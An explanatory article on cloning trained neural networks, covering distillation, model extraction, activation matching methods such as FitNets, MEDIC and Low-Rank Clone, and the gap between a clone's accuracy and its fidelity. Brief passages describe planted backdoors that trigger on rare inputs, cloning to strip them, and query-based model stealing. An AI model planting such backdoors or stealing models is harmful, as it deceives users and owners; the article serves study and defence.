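# Cloning trained neural networks: how a copy is made and what it preserves

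## What counts as a copy of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or codes that stand for words, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Cloning a trained network means building a second network that reproduces the behaviour of the first. This is called distillation when developers do it to their own networks, and model extraction or model stealing when outsiders do it, usually without consent. The method is much the same in both cases. The copier collects answers or internal signals from the network being copied (the base network) and uses them to build another (the clone). Many papers use the terms teacher and student, or victim and substitute, for the pair.

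### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed non-linear function. Most research on copying uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output of this function is the neuron's activation for that input. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. From here on, "weights" includes the biases unless the two are mentioned together.

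The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The full list of probabilities is a soft label, and the most probable class, "cat", is a hard label. A language model works in the same way, except that its classes are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step it scores all of them as candidates for what comes next, and the text a user reads is chosen from those scores one piece at a time.

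Training sets a network's weights, starting from random values. Each step measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples, using a formula called the loss, and calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of some weight and the step size is 0.1, a weight of 2 becomes 1.95. Repeating this step many thousands of times is called stochastic gradient descent. The examples usually come with correct answers, but the same procedure trains a clone if those answers are replaced with the base network's outputs or activations.

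### Copying the file, or training a clone

Anyone who has a network's weight file can copy it like any other file. The copy keeps everything, including the network's accuracy, its mistakes, any rule someone planted in it, and properties nobody has noticed yet.

A trained clone, by contrast, starts from its own weights and changes only in response to the loss. The loss forces it to agree with the original only on the training inputs, and only as far as training succeeds. Its behaviour on all other inputs depends on its architecture, its starting weights, and which solution gradient descent favours among the many that fit the data.

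Rerunning a network's original training only sometimes produces an exact copy. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the same starting weights and order of examples, runs on ordinary processors ended in identical weights. On graphics processors, even with both held fixed, irregularities in the hardware made the weights diverge within 100 steps, and the finished networks gave different answers on 3.7% of the test images.

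### Four kinds of sameness

"The same network" can mean at least four things:

- same weights: every weight and bias in the clone equals its counterpart in the base network;
- same function: the two networks give the same output on every possible input;
- same outputs on a chosen set: they give the same output on some particular collection of inputs, such as a test set;
- same activations: on some collection of inputs, each neuron inside the clone produces the same number as its counterpart in the base network.

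Two networks with the same design and the same weights are also the same in the other three senses. The reverse implications mostly fail, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why. Its input is a single number x. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(2x − 1), and neuron 2 computes ReLU(−x + 3). The output is 3 times the first activation plus 2 times the second. The table lists each neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

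| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Activations at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 3, 2 | 3 and 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 3, 2 | 2, −1, 3 | 1 and 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 scaled by 10 | 20, −10, 0.3 | −1, 3, 2 | 30 and 1 | 11 | 6 |

Swapping neurons doesn't change the output because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Scaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Neuron 1's activation grows tenfold, and dividing its outgoing weight by ten cancels the growth. The three networks therefore agree at every x, not only the two in the table. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and each neuron can be scaled by any positive factor, so an infinite family of weight files computes the same function. This is why Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity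 Extraction of Neural Networks*, call it impossible to extract a ReLU network's exact weights from its outputs. The outputs can reveal at most which family the base network belongs to.

Phuong and Lampert, in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, showed that reordering and scaling are the only ways to change the weights and keep the function for designs whose layers never get wider from input to output. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved a similar result that also covers convolutional and residual networks, the usual designs for images. No other sufficiently regular rule that applies to every setting of the weights preserves the function. Individual networks can still allow other changes that keep the function, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out. The simplest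 case is a dead neuron, whose activation is zero on every input, so its outgoing weight can take any value.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have symmetries. Their layers contain parallel units called attention heads and add up the heads' outputs, so reordering the heads does not change the result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes others inside each head, where a change to one matrix cancels a change to another.

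The table also shows that networks with the same function can have different activations. These differences can go much further than reordering and rescaling. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer networks without ReLU, for which they could write down every set of weights that solves a task equally well. They picked a set that made the hidden activations for a list of items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. The network still solved its task, which was unrelated to that shape. But when they required the network to tolerate small random changes in its weights, the arrangement of the activations had to follow the task.

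Two networks can have the same hidden activations and still produce different outputs. For example, changing the outgoing weights of the original network's two neurons from 3 and 2 to 1 and 1 leaves their activations unchanged but lowers the output at x = 2 from 11 to 4. If the logits also match on a given set of inputs, the outputs on those inputs match too.

The advantage of matching activations is that it largely determines the weights. Neuron 1 of the original gives 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, so its weight must be 2 and its bias −1. A neuron with more incoming weights needs more inputs, which must be varied enough and all make the neuron active. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), who clone by matching activations neuron by neuron in *MEDIC*, likewise observe that faithful cloning tends to reproduce the original weight values. But if a neuron stays at zero on all the chosen inputs, matching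 it reveals very little about its weights, because a great many weights would keep it at zero.

### Agreement on the test set

Sameness of outputs on a chosen set of inputs does not imply any of the other three kinds of sameness. For example, we can add three neurons to the original two-neuron network, ReLU(x − 2), ReLU(x − 2.5) and ReLU(x − 3), with outgoing weights of 100, −200 and 100. Their contributions sum to zero except when x is between 2 and 3. A tester who tries every whole number from minus a million to a million will find no difference between the two networks, but at x = 2.5 the original gives 13 and the enlarged one gives 63.

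Such a bump can be even harder to find when the network has more inputs. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network with 3k hidden neurons can use k inputs to confine the bump to one part in pᵏ of the input space, where p is the number of values each input can take. For ten pixels with 256 levels each, thirty neurons are enough, and finding the bump takes about 10²⁴ queries in the worst case. Having both sets of weights does not solve the problem in general, because deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case.

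Some people plant backdoors in networks, which are rules that make a network misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoored network as one that generalises like the original but departs from it on a sparse subset of inputs. Clones made without malice also diverge from the original outside the test set. Jagielski and colleagues trained clones of a classifier of clothing images. Clones trained with the original's random seeds still matched it on only 65.7% of inputs made of random noise, compared with 93.7% of test images. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

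A claim that two networks are functionally equivalent must specify a domain of inputs and a tolerance. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) defines the tolerance with two numbers, ε and δ. The clone's output must be within a relative error ε of the base network's, with probability at least 1 − δ over the domain. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the outputs differ by at most 1% on at least 95% of inputs.

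### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the clone gives the base network's answer, correct or not. (One can also measure fidelity on the probabilities, which is stricter: 0.99 for "cat" and 0.51 for "cat" are the same hard label.)

Equal accuracy guarantees little fidelity. Suppose two networks answer the same 100 questions, and one gets questions 1 to 10 wrong while the other gets 11 to 20 wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but they agree on only 80 questions. If both had given the same wrong answers to questions 1 to 10 and got the rest right, they would agree on all 100. Two networks with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80 of the questions, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. In general, the rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

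Real networks fall between these extremes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that independently trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, each about 92% accurate, disagreed on about 8% of test images, though their error rates would have allowed disagreement on nearly 17%. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand classes, networks with 76% accuracy disagreed on 15%. Training on the same data was enough to produce about 92% agreement on CIFAR-10 without any cloning, so a clone's fidelity means little unless one also knows how well an independently trained network would score.

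Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the base network is imperfect, because a faithful clone has to repeat errors that an accurate clone has to correct. Fidelity also matters outside of attacks. When a company replaces a model with a newer version, changed predictions that don't improve accuracy can disrupt systems built around the old one. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) discusses this problem, which is known in industry as churn.

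### Why people clone, and what they can see

Someone who has a network's weights can compute any of its outputs, but anyone limited to queries sees only what the owner chooses to return. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of query access: the winning label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, all the probabilities, and the logits. More access generally makes copying easier. The logits contain slightly more information than the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

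| Purpose | What the copier usually sees | Sameness wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a network | Everything, from weights to probabilities | High accuracy at a smaller size |
| Clean a suspect network | Weights and activations, on a small set of trusted inputs | Same outputs on ordinary inputs, different ones on triggered inputs |
| Steal a network | Probabilities, a single label, or text only | High accuracy, with few queries |
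| Study a network from outside | Probabilities, a single label, or text only | High fidelity, ideally the same function |

A developer who compresses a network usually trains a smaller design whose neurons have no one-to-one counterparts in the original, so it is natural to match the outputs. Cleaning is unusual because the copier wants the copy to differ from the original in one respect. Xu and colleagues keep the original design so that they can pair the clone's neurons with the original's, and then choose which activations the clone should match.

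People who steal a network want to avoid the cost of training one. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say networks are exposed to theft because companies sell predictions through public interfaces, which have to answer queries to be useful. An attacker who can only query a network can also build a clone, study its internals, and use it to find adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong) that will also fool the base network. The clone has to be faithful to the base network, mistakes included, because a more accurate clone may lack the weakness the attacker hopes to find. Someone copying a language model may see only the text it produces, and not the probabilities from which each word was chosen.

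## How is a clone trained to match the base network's internal activations?

A copier who has the base network's weights can run the network on any input, record the activation of every neuron, and train a clone to reproduce those numbers. At each training step, the copier feeds the same batch of inputs to both networks and adjusts the clone's weights to reduce the squared differences between chosen pairs of activations. The base network's weights stay fixed. The methods differ mainly in which activations they compare and how they handle a clone that has a different number of neurons from the base network.

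### Hints for a thinner network

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted clones with more layers than the base network but fewer neurons in each. Neurons in such a clone have no natural partners. The researchers therefore picked the middle layer of each network and put a small trainable function, called a regressor, between them. The regressor takes the clone's activations and tries to predict the base network's, which serve as a "hint". The loss is

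½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here u(x) is the list of activations in the base network's middle layer, v(x) is the shorter list from the clone's middle layer, r is the regressor, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For example, if the base layer gives (2, 0, 1) and the regressor predicts (1.5, 0, 2), the loss is ½(0.25 + 0 + 1) = 0.625.

Training has two stages. First, the clone's lower half and the regressor are trained together to reduce this loss. The regressor is then discarded, and the whole clone is trained on the correct labels and the base network's output probabilities. The hint is used only in the first stage, to give the second a better starting point.

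That starting point greatly helped thin, deep networks, which are hard to train. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, Romero and colleagues could train networks of up to five layers from labels alone and up to seven when they added the base network's outputs. With hints, they trained a network of thirteen layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the base network misclassified 0.55% of test images. A clone with a twelfth of its parameters misclassified 1.9% when it learned from labels alone, 0.65% when it also learned from the base network's outputs, and 0.51% with hints.

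Class labels were a poor substitute for the hint. When the researchers trained the clone's lower half to predict the labels, the full network then failed to learn. Supervising every layer with labels worked, but reached only 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.61% with a hint. The researchers suggest that labels are too aggressive a target for a middle layer, and that a layer trained on them may discard information that later layers need.

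The 91.61% clone was more accurate than its base network, which scored 90.18%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 1.43% of the test images. Training with the hint requires only that the base network's activations be predictable from the clone's, so the clone can hold the same information in a different order or at a different scale. Romero and colleagues placed the hint in the middle of the clone to leave it some of this freedom, warning that a hint placed too deep can constrain the clone too much.

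### Attention maps and slopes

Layers of different widths can also be compared by reducing each one to a summary of the same size. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) describes one such summary, the attention map, which Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis introduced. A layer in an image network usually has many channels, each with one activation for every position in a grid laid over the image. The attention map contains, for each position, the sum of the squared activations across channels, so activations of 3 and 4 give 25. The loss is the distance between the two networks' maps after each map is scaled to length one. The map shows where in the image a layer responds strongly but not which channel responded, since activations of 5 and 0 also give 25. The two grids must be the same size, but the number of channels can differ.

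Srinivas and Fleuret themselves matched slopes. A network's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. Its size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so it allows a comparison between any two designs. They showed that matching Jacobians is nearly the same as matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs. If T is the base network, S the clone, J their Jacobians and ξ random noise with a small standard deviation σ, the average squared gap is

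E‖T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ)‖² ≈ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖² + σ²‖J_T(x) − J_S(x)‖²

Suppose two networks with one input and one output agree at x, but their slopes there differ by 3. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x, the average squared gap between their outputs is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Matching the slopes removes this gap without generating any noisy inputs.

The researchers tested this with a nine-layer base network and a four-layer clone on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The base network reached 64.78% accuracy after training on the full dataset. The table shows the clone's accuracy.

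| Training images per class | Labels only | Labels and logits | Labels, logits and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.9% | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| 500 (all) | 54.3% | 56.7% | 54.6% |

Matching slopes helped when images were scarce but hurt when the clone had the full dataset. Slopes are also harder to match in deeper layers. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried to match the slopes of attention maps, training reduced the slope loss by 26% at the shallowest layers they tried but by only about 1% at the deepest.

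### Pairing neurons one to one

Regressors and summaries are unnecessary when the clone has the base network's design, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. They start the clone from random weights. In its plain form, their cloning loss for one input is

L_clone = (1/m) Σᵢ ((aᵢ − cᵢ)/σᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the base network, cᵢ is its partner's activation in the clone, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the base neuron's activation across inputs, and m is the number of neurons. (Their full method replaces 1/m with weights that vary by image and neuron, in order to leave backdoors behind.)

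Dividing by σᵢ stops neurons with large activations from dominating the loss. Suppose one neuron varies by 50 and the clone misses it by 5, while another varies by 0.1 and the clone misses it by 0.05. The second error is larger relative to its neuron's variation, but the squared errors are 25 for the first neuron and 0.0025 for the second. Dividing each error by σᵢ before squaring gives 0.01 and 0.25 instead. Xu and colleagues report that without this step, the differences in range make it hard for training to converge.

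The full loss adds an ordinary classification loss, computed from the correct labels:

L = L_classification + 10 · L_clone

The two terms conflict wherever the base network is wrong, and the factor of 10 favours copying.

Xu and colleagues match the outputs of every convolution, normalisation and fully connected layer, treating each position in a channel as a separate neuron. In these designs ReLU is a separate step applied afterwards, so the matched values include negative ones that ReLU would set to zero. These values provide information about a neuron's weights even on images where its output after ReLU is zero. The method needs both networks to behave predictably during training. Xu and colleagues had to remove dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, from one of the designs they tested because it made convergence harder.

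This loss is much stricter than a FitNets hint. Of the three small networks in the previous section that computed the same function, only the original would have a loss of zero.

### What the extra numbers buy

Activations are so informative because they add many equations that the clone's weights must satisfy. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and 10 logits, a rough count gives 10 equations per image from the logits and another 512 from the hidden layer.

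This network has 517,642 weights and biases. At 10 equations per image, the copier needs at least 51,765 images to have as many equations as unknowns. If the copier can see each hidden neuron's sum before ReLU, about 1,001 images can be enough, because each neuron has 1,001 unknowns and each image supplies one equation for them. These equations are also easier to solve, because each involves a single neuron and is linear in its weights, whereas a logit depends on both layers' weights multiplied together. Real images provide less information than this count suggests, because many are similar and give nearly the same equations.

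Xu and colleagues make a more formal argument. They derive an upper bound on how much the expected loss of a copy trained on a small sample exceeds the base network's. The bound is the sum of three terms: the copy's excess loss on the sample, an allowance for an unlucky sample, and a complexity term. In practice, the excess loss on the sample is close to zero for both cloning and distillation, and the allowance is the same for both. The bounds for the two methods therefore differ mainly in the complexity term, which measures how much the copy can still vary relative to the base network after matching what it was trained to match.

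To bound this term, they split the gap between the two networks' logits. Let g* be the base network's hidden activations and H* the weights that turn them into logits, and let g and H be the clone's. Then

Hg − H*g* = H(g − g*) + (H − H*)g*

For example, suppose a base neuron has activation 3 and outgoing weight 3, and the clone has 3.1 for both. The output gap is 9.61 − 9 = 0.61. The first part of the split, which comes from the difference in activations, is 3.1 × 0.1 = 0.31. The second, which comes from the difference in outgoing weights, is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. Matching the activations shrinks the first part, but the second depends on how close the outgoing weights are.

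A copier who matches activations therefore has two ways to bound the complexity. Call the bound that comes from the logits alone A, and the one that comes from the split B. Leaving out a factor common to both methods, the results are

- distillation: complexity ≤ A
- cloning: complexity ≤ min(A, B)

The bound for cloning is the smaller of A and B, and the bound for distillation is A. The cloning bound is therefore never looser than the distillation bound, and it is tighter only if B is smaller than A.

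The proof covers a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, although Xu and colleagues say the argument extends to deeper networks. The comparison assumes that both methods leave the clone's logits equally free to vary, so that A has the same value in both lines. It shows only that the upper bound on the error is lower, so the error itself may not be.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, cloning with 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images, lost a negligible amount of accuracy. Distilling the logits and training from scratch both lost noticeably more accuracy on small samples. The experiment did not measure how often the clone repeated the base network's mistakes.

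### Building a clone out of a language model's weights

A clone with the same design as its base network is no smaller than the original. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Low-Rank Clone, a method that shrinks a language model while keeping most of the one-to-one pairs.

A transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer for each token (a word or word fragment), and the length of this list is called the hidden size. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block expands the list with two matrices, "gate" and "up", combines the results, and shrinks the list back with a third matrix, "down". One clone, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, halves the hidden size from 3,072 to 1,536 but has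 the same 28 layers, attention heads and 8,192 feed-forward neurons per layer as the base network.

The method has four steps:

1. **Generate the clone's weights.** Each weight matrix W in the base network gets a trainable projection matrix P, and the clone's matrix is the product WP. For the "up" matrix, W is 8,192 by 3,072 and P is 3,072 by 1,536, so WP is 8,192 by 1,536. Each row of WP contains the incoming weights of one feed-forward neuron, and each of these is a mixture of the same neuron's weights in the base network.
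2. **Run both networks on the same text.** The queries, keys and values inside the attention block have the same size in both networks, as do the outputs of "gate" and "up", so the loss compares them directly. The final outputs of the two blocks are shorter in the clone. For these, the loss first multiplies the base network's output by P.
3. **Adjust the projections.** The total loss is L = L_KL + L_LM + αL_clone. The first term compares the two networks' probabilities for the next token, the second measures how well the clone predicts the real next token, and the third adds up all the squared activation gaps, with a weight α. Training changes only the projections and some scaling factors, which make up less than 1% of the trainable numbers.
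4. **Save the products.** Once training ends, the copier multiplies out every WP and stores the results as an ordinary, smaller model. The base network is no longer needed.

Step 2 uses the same P that generated the clone's weights, whereas earlier methods trained separate matrices to align outputs of different lengths. Hao and colleagues justify this with a lemma. Suppose the clone's "gate" and "up" outputs match the base network's exactly. Both networks then feed the same list s into their "down" matrices. The base network's output is sW, and the clone's is s(WP), which equals (sW)P. The clone's output is therefore the base network's output multiplied by P, so no separate matrix is needed to align them.

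For example, let s be (2, 1), let the rows of W be (1, 3) and (4, 0), and let P be a column containing 0.5 and 1. The base network's output is (6, 6), and multiplying it by P gives 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 9. The clone's weights, WP, are 3.5 and 2, so its output is 2 × 3.5 + 1 × 2 = 9.

The lemma covers one block at a time and assumes that everything before the "down" matrix matches perfectly. It can't match on every input, because the clone has to compute those 8,192 activations from a list half as long. Each block also has its own P. A transformer adds up the outputs of its blocks, so the clone's running total is a sum of differently projected pieces, which in general is not a projection of the base network's total.

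Hao and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time in short runs of 2.5 billion tokens. A variant with separate alignment matrices trained more slowly and ended up worse. Without any activation loss, the clone took more than twice as long to reach the same prediction loss. A comparison method that started from random weights and matched attention and layer outputs took about 2.7 times as long. The table shows the final prediction loss after removing a single term from the activation loss (lower is better).

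| Term removed | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.639 |
| Attention query | 2.630 |
| Attention key | 2.629 |
| Attention value | 2.639 |
| Attention output | 2.636 |
| Feed-forward gate | 2.677 |
| Feed-forward up | 2.639 |
| Feed-forward down | 2.651 |

Only the "gate" and "down" terms mattered much. Removing the query or key term lowered the loss slightly, though differences of 0.01 between single runs may be noise. When the researchers removed all the attention terms together, the clone learned slowly at first but nearly caught up. Removing all the feed-forward terms did lasting damage, which the researchers think is because feed-forward blocks store most of a model's factual knowledge.

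To test whether neurons at the same positions in a base network and its clone still correspond after training, researchers found the 50 feed-forward neurons in a base network that responded most strongly to factual questions, then switched off the neurons at those positions in the clone. The clone's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, while switching off 50 random neurons left it at 0.49. So the correspondence survived training, at least for these neurons.

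### A good small model or a good copy?

In the best-known result from Hao and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter clone made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 64.98 on nine benchmarks, while Alibaba's own Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.17. The clone had trained on 20 billion tokens and Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion, or 1,800 times as many. The gap in scores is probably not due to chance variation in training, since retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter clone with another random seed changed its average by only 0.18. But the ranking depends on the test. On four benchmarks with five worked examples in each prompt, Qwen3-1.7B led by 63.40 to 62.23.

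Every weight in the clone is a mixture of the base network's trained weights, so the token counts leave out the training that produced those weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter clone, the paper reports that the base network, Llama-3.2-3B, needed 9 trillion tokens and that cloning added 10 billion. The method therefore takes very little additional training for someone who already has a good base network, but it doesn't show that 20 billion tokens are enough to train a model of this quality from scratch.

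Beating another small model is also weak evidence of how much of the base network the clone has kept. On the factual questions from the neuron experiment, the base network scored 0.85 and the clone scored 0.48, a drop of over two fifths. The clone is therefore a poor copy, even if clones made this way are strong models for their size.

### How heavily to weight the activations

Training a clone on several losses requires a compromise between them. Suppose a single activation c should be 2 to match the base network, but 3 would give the best predictions. Minimising (c − 3)² + λ(c − 2)², where λ is the weight on matching, gives c = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). This is 2.83 for λ = 0.2, 2.5 for λ = 1 and 2.09 for λ = 10. A higher λ makes the clone a closer copy but increases the other losses.

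Hao and colleagues found that benchmark scores rose and then fell as they increased the weight α. The clone got too little guidance when α was low, and large gradients made training unstable when it was high. They suggest that a smaller clone may not be able to imitate its base network so closely. They chose an α of 0.2 for one model and 0.5 for two others.

In *Demystifying Low-Rank Knowledge Distillation in Large Language Models*, Soarez, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the same question at a much smaller scale, with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) as the base network and clones a tenth of its size. The best weight for the activation loss was around 1.0. Below that, they write, too little knowledge transfers, and above it the activation loss may interfere with learning to predict text. The base network had a perplexity of 18.3 (lower means better text prediction), the full clone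 20.5, and a clone trained without the activation loss 22.3. Removing the loss on the output probabilities instead did more harm, raising perplexity to 23.5.

Their theoretical case is weaker. They argue that reducing the activation loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one network's activations reveal about the other's. The proof assumes that −log(1 − ρ²) is at least as large as −log(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired activations. At ρ = 0.5 these are 0.29 and 0.69, so the inequality is reversed. The general idea still holds in their simplified setting, where activations are normally distributed, because mutual information rises as a positive correlation gets stronger. But this doesn't establish how much weight to give the activation loss.

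Knowing the best weight for one method also doesn't help in choosing the weight for another. Xu and colleagues use 10, but they divide each gap by the neuron's standard deviation and average over all neurons. In a loss without that division, multiplying all the activations by ten multiplies the activation term by a hundred. Anyone training a clone has to tune the weight again for each loss formula and each pair of networks.

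### Copying a single function

In *Partial Network Cloning*, Ye, Liu and Wang (2023) copy only the part of an image classifier that recognises certain classes and insert it into another classifier. They learn a mask that selects the channels most useful for those classes, then search for the best layer at which to attach them to the receiving network. The method is closer to copying weights directly than to training a clone, because the copied weights and the receiving network's existing feature layers stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small adapter and the final layers.

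In one test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the source network's classes were transferred to a receiving network. The combined network was 95.5% accurate on the transferred classes, compared with 97.2% for the source network. Accuracy on the receiving network's original classes fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. The transfer was less accurate when the receiving network's design was very different from the source network's.

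### Where activation matching breaks down

All these methods need access to the base network's internal activations, which in practice means having its weights. Someone who can only send queries to a company's model therefore can't use activation matching.

The copier also needs some correspondence between the two networks' neurons. Identical designs provide this automatically, while a regressor or attention map can replace it with some loss of precision. Low-Rank Clone also depends on this correspondence, so Hao and colleagues kept the feed-forward layers at full width, which limits how small the clone can be. However, they showed that a copier can prune the clone afterwards, with some loss of accuracy.

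The hardest requirement to check is that the training inputs exercise the behaviour to be copied. In the enlarged network from the previous section, the three extra neurons cancel out except for a bump between x = 2 and x = 3. This network shows how a copier can match every activation and still miss something. On whole-number inputs, the extra neurons don't change the outputs. A copier who matches activations still finds them, because all three are active from x = 4 upwards, and can work out their incoming weights exactly.

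But the outgoing weights remain unknown. In the base network they are 100, −200 and 100, but any weights of the form a, −2a and a cancel out at every whole number. A clone with a = 0 would match every activation and output in its training data and still lack the bump. Adding the input x = 2.5 to the training data would determine a, but the copier would have to know to include it.

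## How closely does a clone match when it is trained on outputs alone?

Someone who cannot see the base network's activations can still train a clone on its outputs. Such clones often score about as well as the base network, but they match it less closely than their scores suggest. On a hard image task, a clone with the same design as its base network can give a different answer on more than a fifth of the test images.

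### The distillation loss

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The clone learns from soft labels, which the copier softens further by dividing every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the base network's logit for class i, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. The same formula turns the clone's logits into probabilities qᵢ. The loss for one input is

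L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − w log q*

where q* is the probability that the clone gives to the correct class at T = 1, and w is a weight. The first term is smallest when the clone's probabilities equal the base network's. The second is the ordinary classification loss. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low w, and a copier who doesn't know the correct labels can leave this term out. The factor T² makes up for a side effect of the temperature, which shrinks the first term's gradients by roughly that factor. After training, the clone runs at T = 1.

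Suppose the base network is given a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck. A partly trained clone outputs 8, 2 and 2. Its top answer is correct, but it treats dog and truck as equally unlikely. The last three rows of the table show how strongly each kind of label pushes the clone's logits up or down in a training step.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
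| Base network's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Base network's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Base network's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Clone's logits | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Clone's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Clone's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.691 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.005 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Push from the soft label, T = 1 | −0.013 | +0.016 | −0.002 |
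| Push from the soft label, T = 4 | −0.105 | +0.362 | −0.257 |

The hard label "cat" contains no information about dogs or trucks, so it lowers both logits equally. The soft label raises the dog logit and lowers the truck logit, because the base network gives this image a higher probability of being a dog than a truck. This effect is weak at T = 1, where both probabilities are tiny, but at T = 4 the effect on the dog logit is more than twenty times as strong.

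As T rises further, the pushes approach 0, +0.67 and −0.67. These are the gaps between the two networks' logits, divided by the number of classes, after shifting each set of logits to average zero. Distillation at a very high temperature is the same as matching the logits directly. Matching logits gives very unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones, which may not help, because ordinary training hardly constrains the logits of unlikely classes, so they can be noisy. On handwritten digits, clones with at least 300 neurons per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Clones with 30 neurons per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a very small clone does better when it ignores the least likely classes.

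### What soft labels add

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when it was trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

They then removed every 3 from the clone's training images. The clone still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It could have learned about threes only from the small probabilities that the base network gave to "3" on images of other digits. Most of its remaining errors came from a bias that was too low for that class. When they raised the bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the clone recognised 98.6% of the threes.

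But better accuracy after distillation does not prove that the clone has learned which classes resemble each other. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained clones with the same design as the originals and found that most of the clones were more accurate. They then repeated the training but randomly shuffled the probabilities of all but the top class, which destroyed the information about class similarity. For four networks on CIFAR-100, between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement remained. That part must come from something else, such as how confident the original network is about each image.

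### Distilling a language model

Each token a language model produces depends on the text before it, so anyone cloning the model has to decide where the training text comes from as well as what the clone should match.

The simplest method requires only text: the base network answers a set of prompts, and the clone learns to predict each token of the answers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls this sequence-level distillation. Each token is a hard label and reveals little about the probabilities behind it. If the base network gives a word a probability of 0.7, a copier who samples that position 100 times can typically estimate that probability only to within about 0.05.

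A copier who can see the probabilities can run both networks over existing text and apply the distillation loss at every position, with tokens in place of classes. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so some copiers keep only the K tokens to which the base network assigns the highest probabilities.

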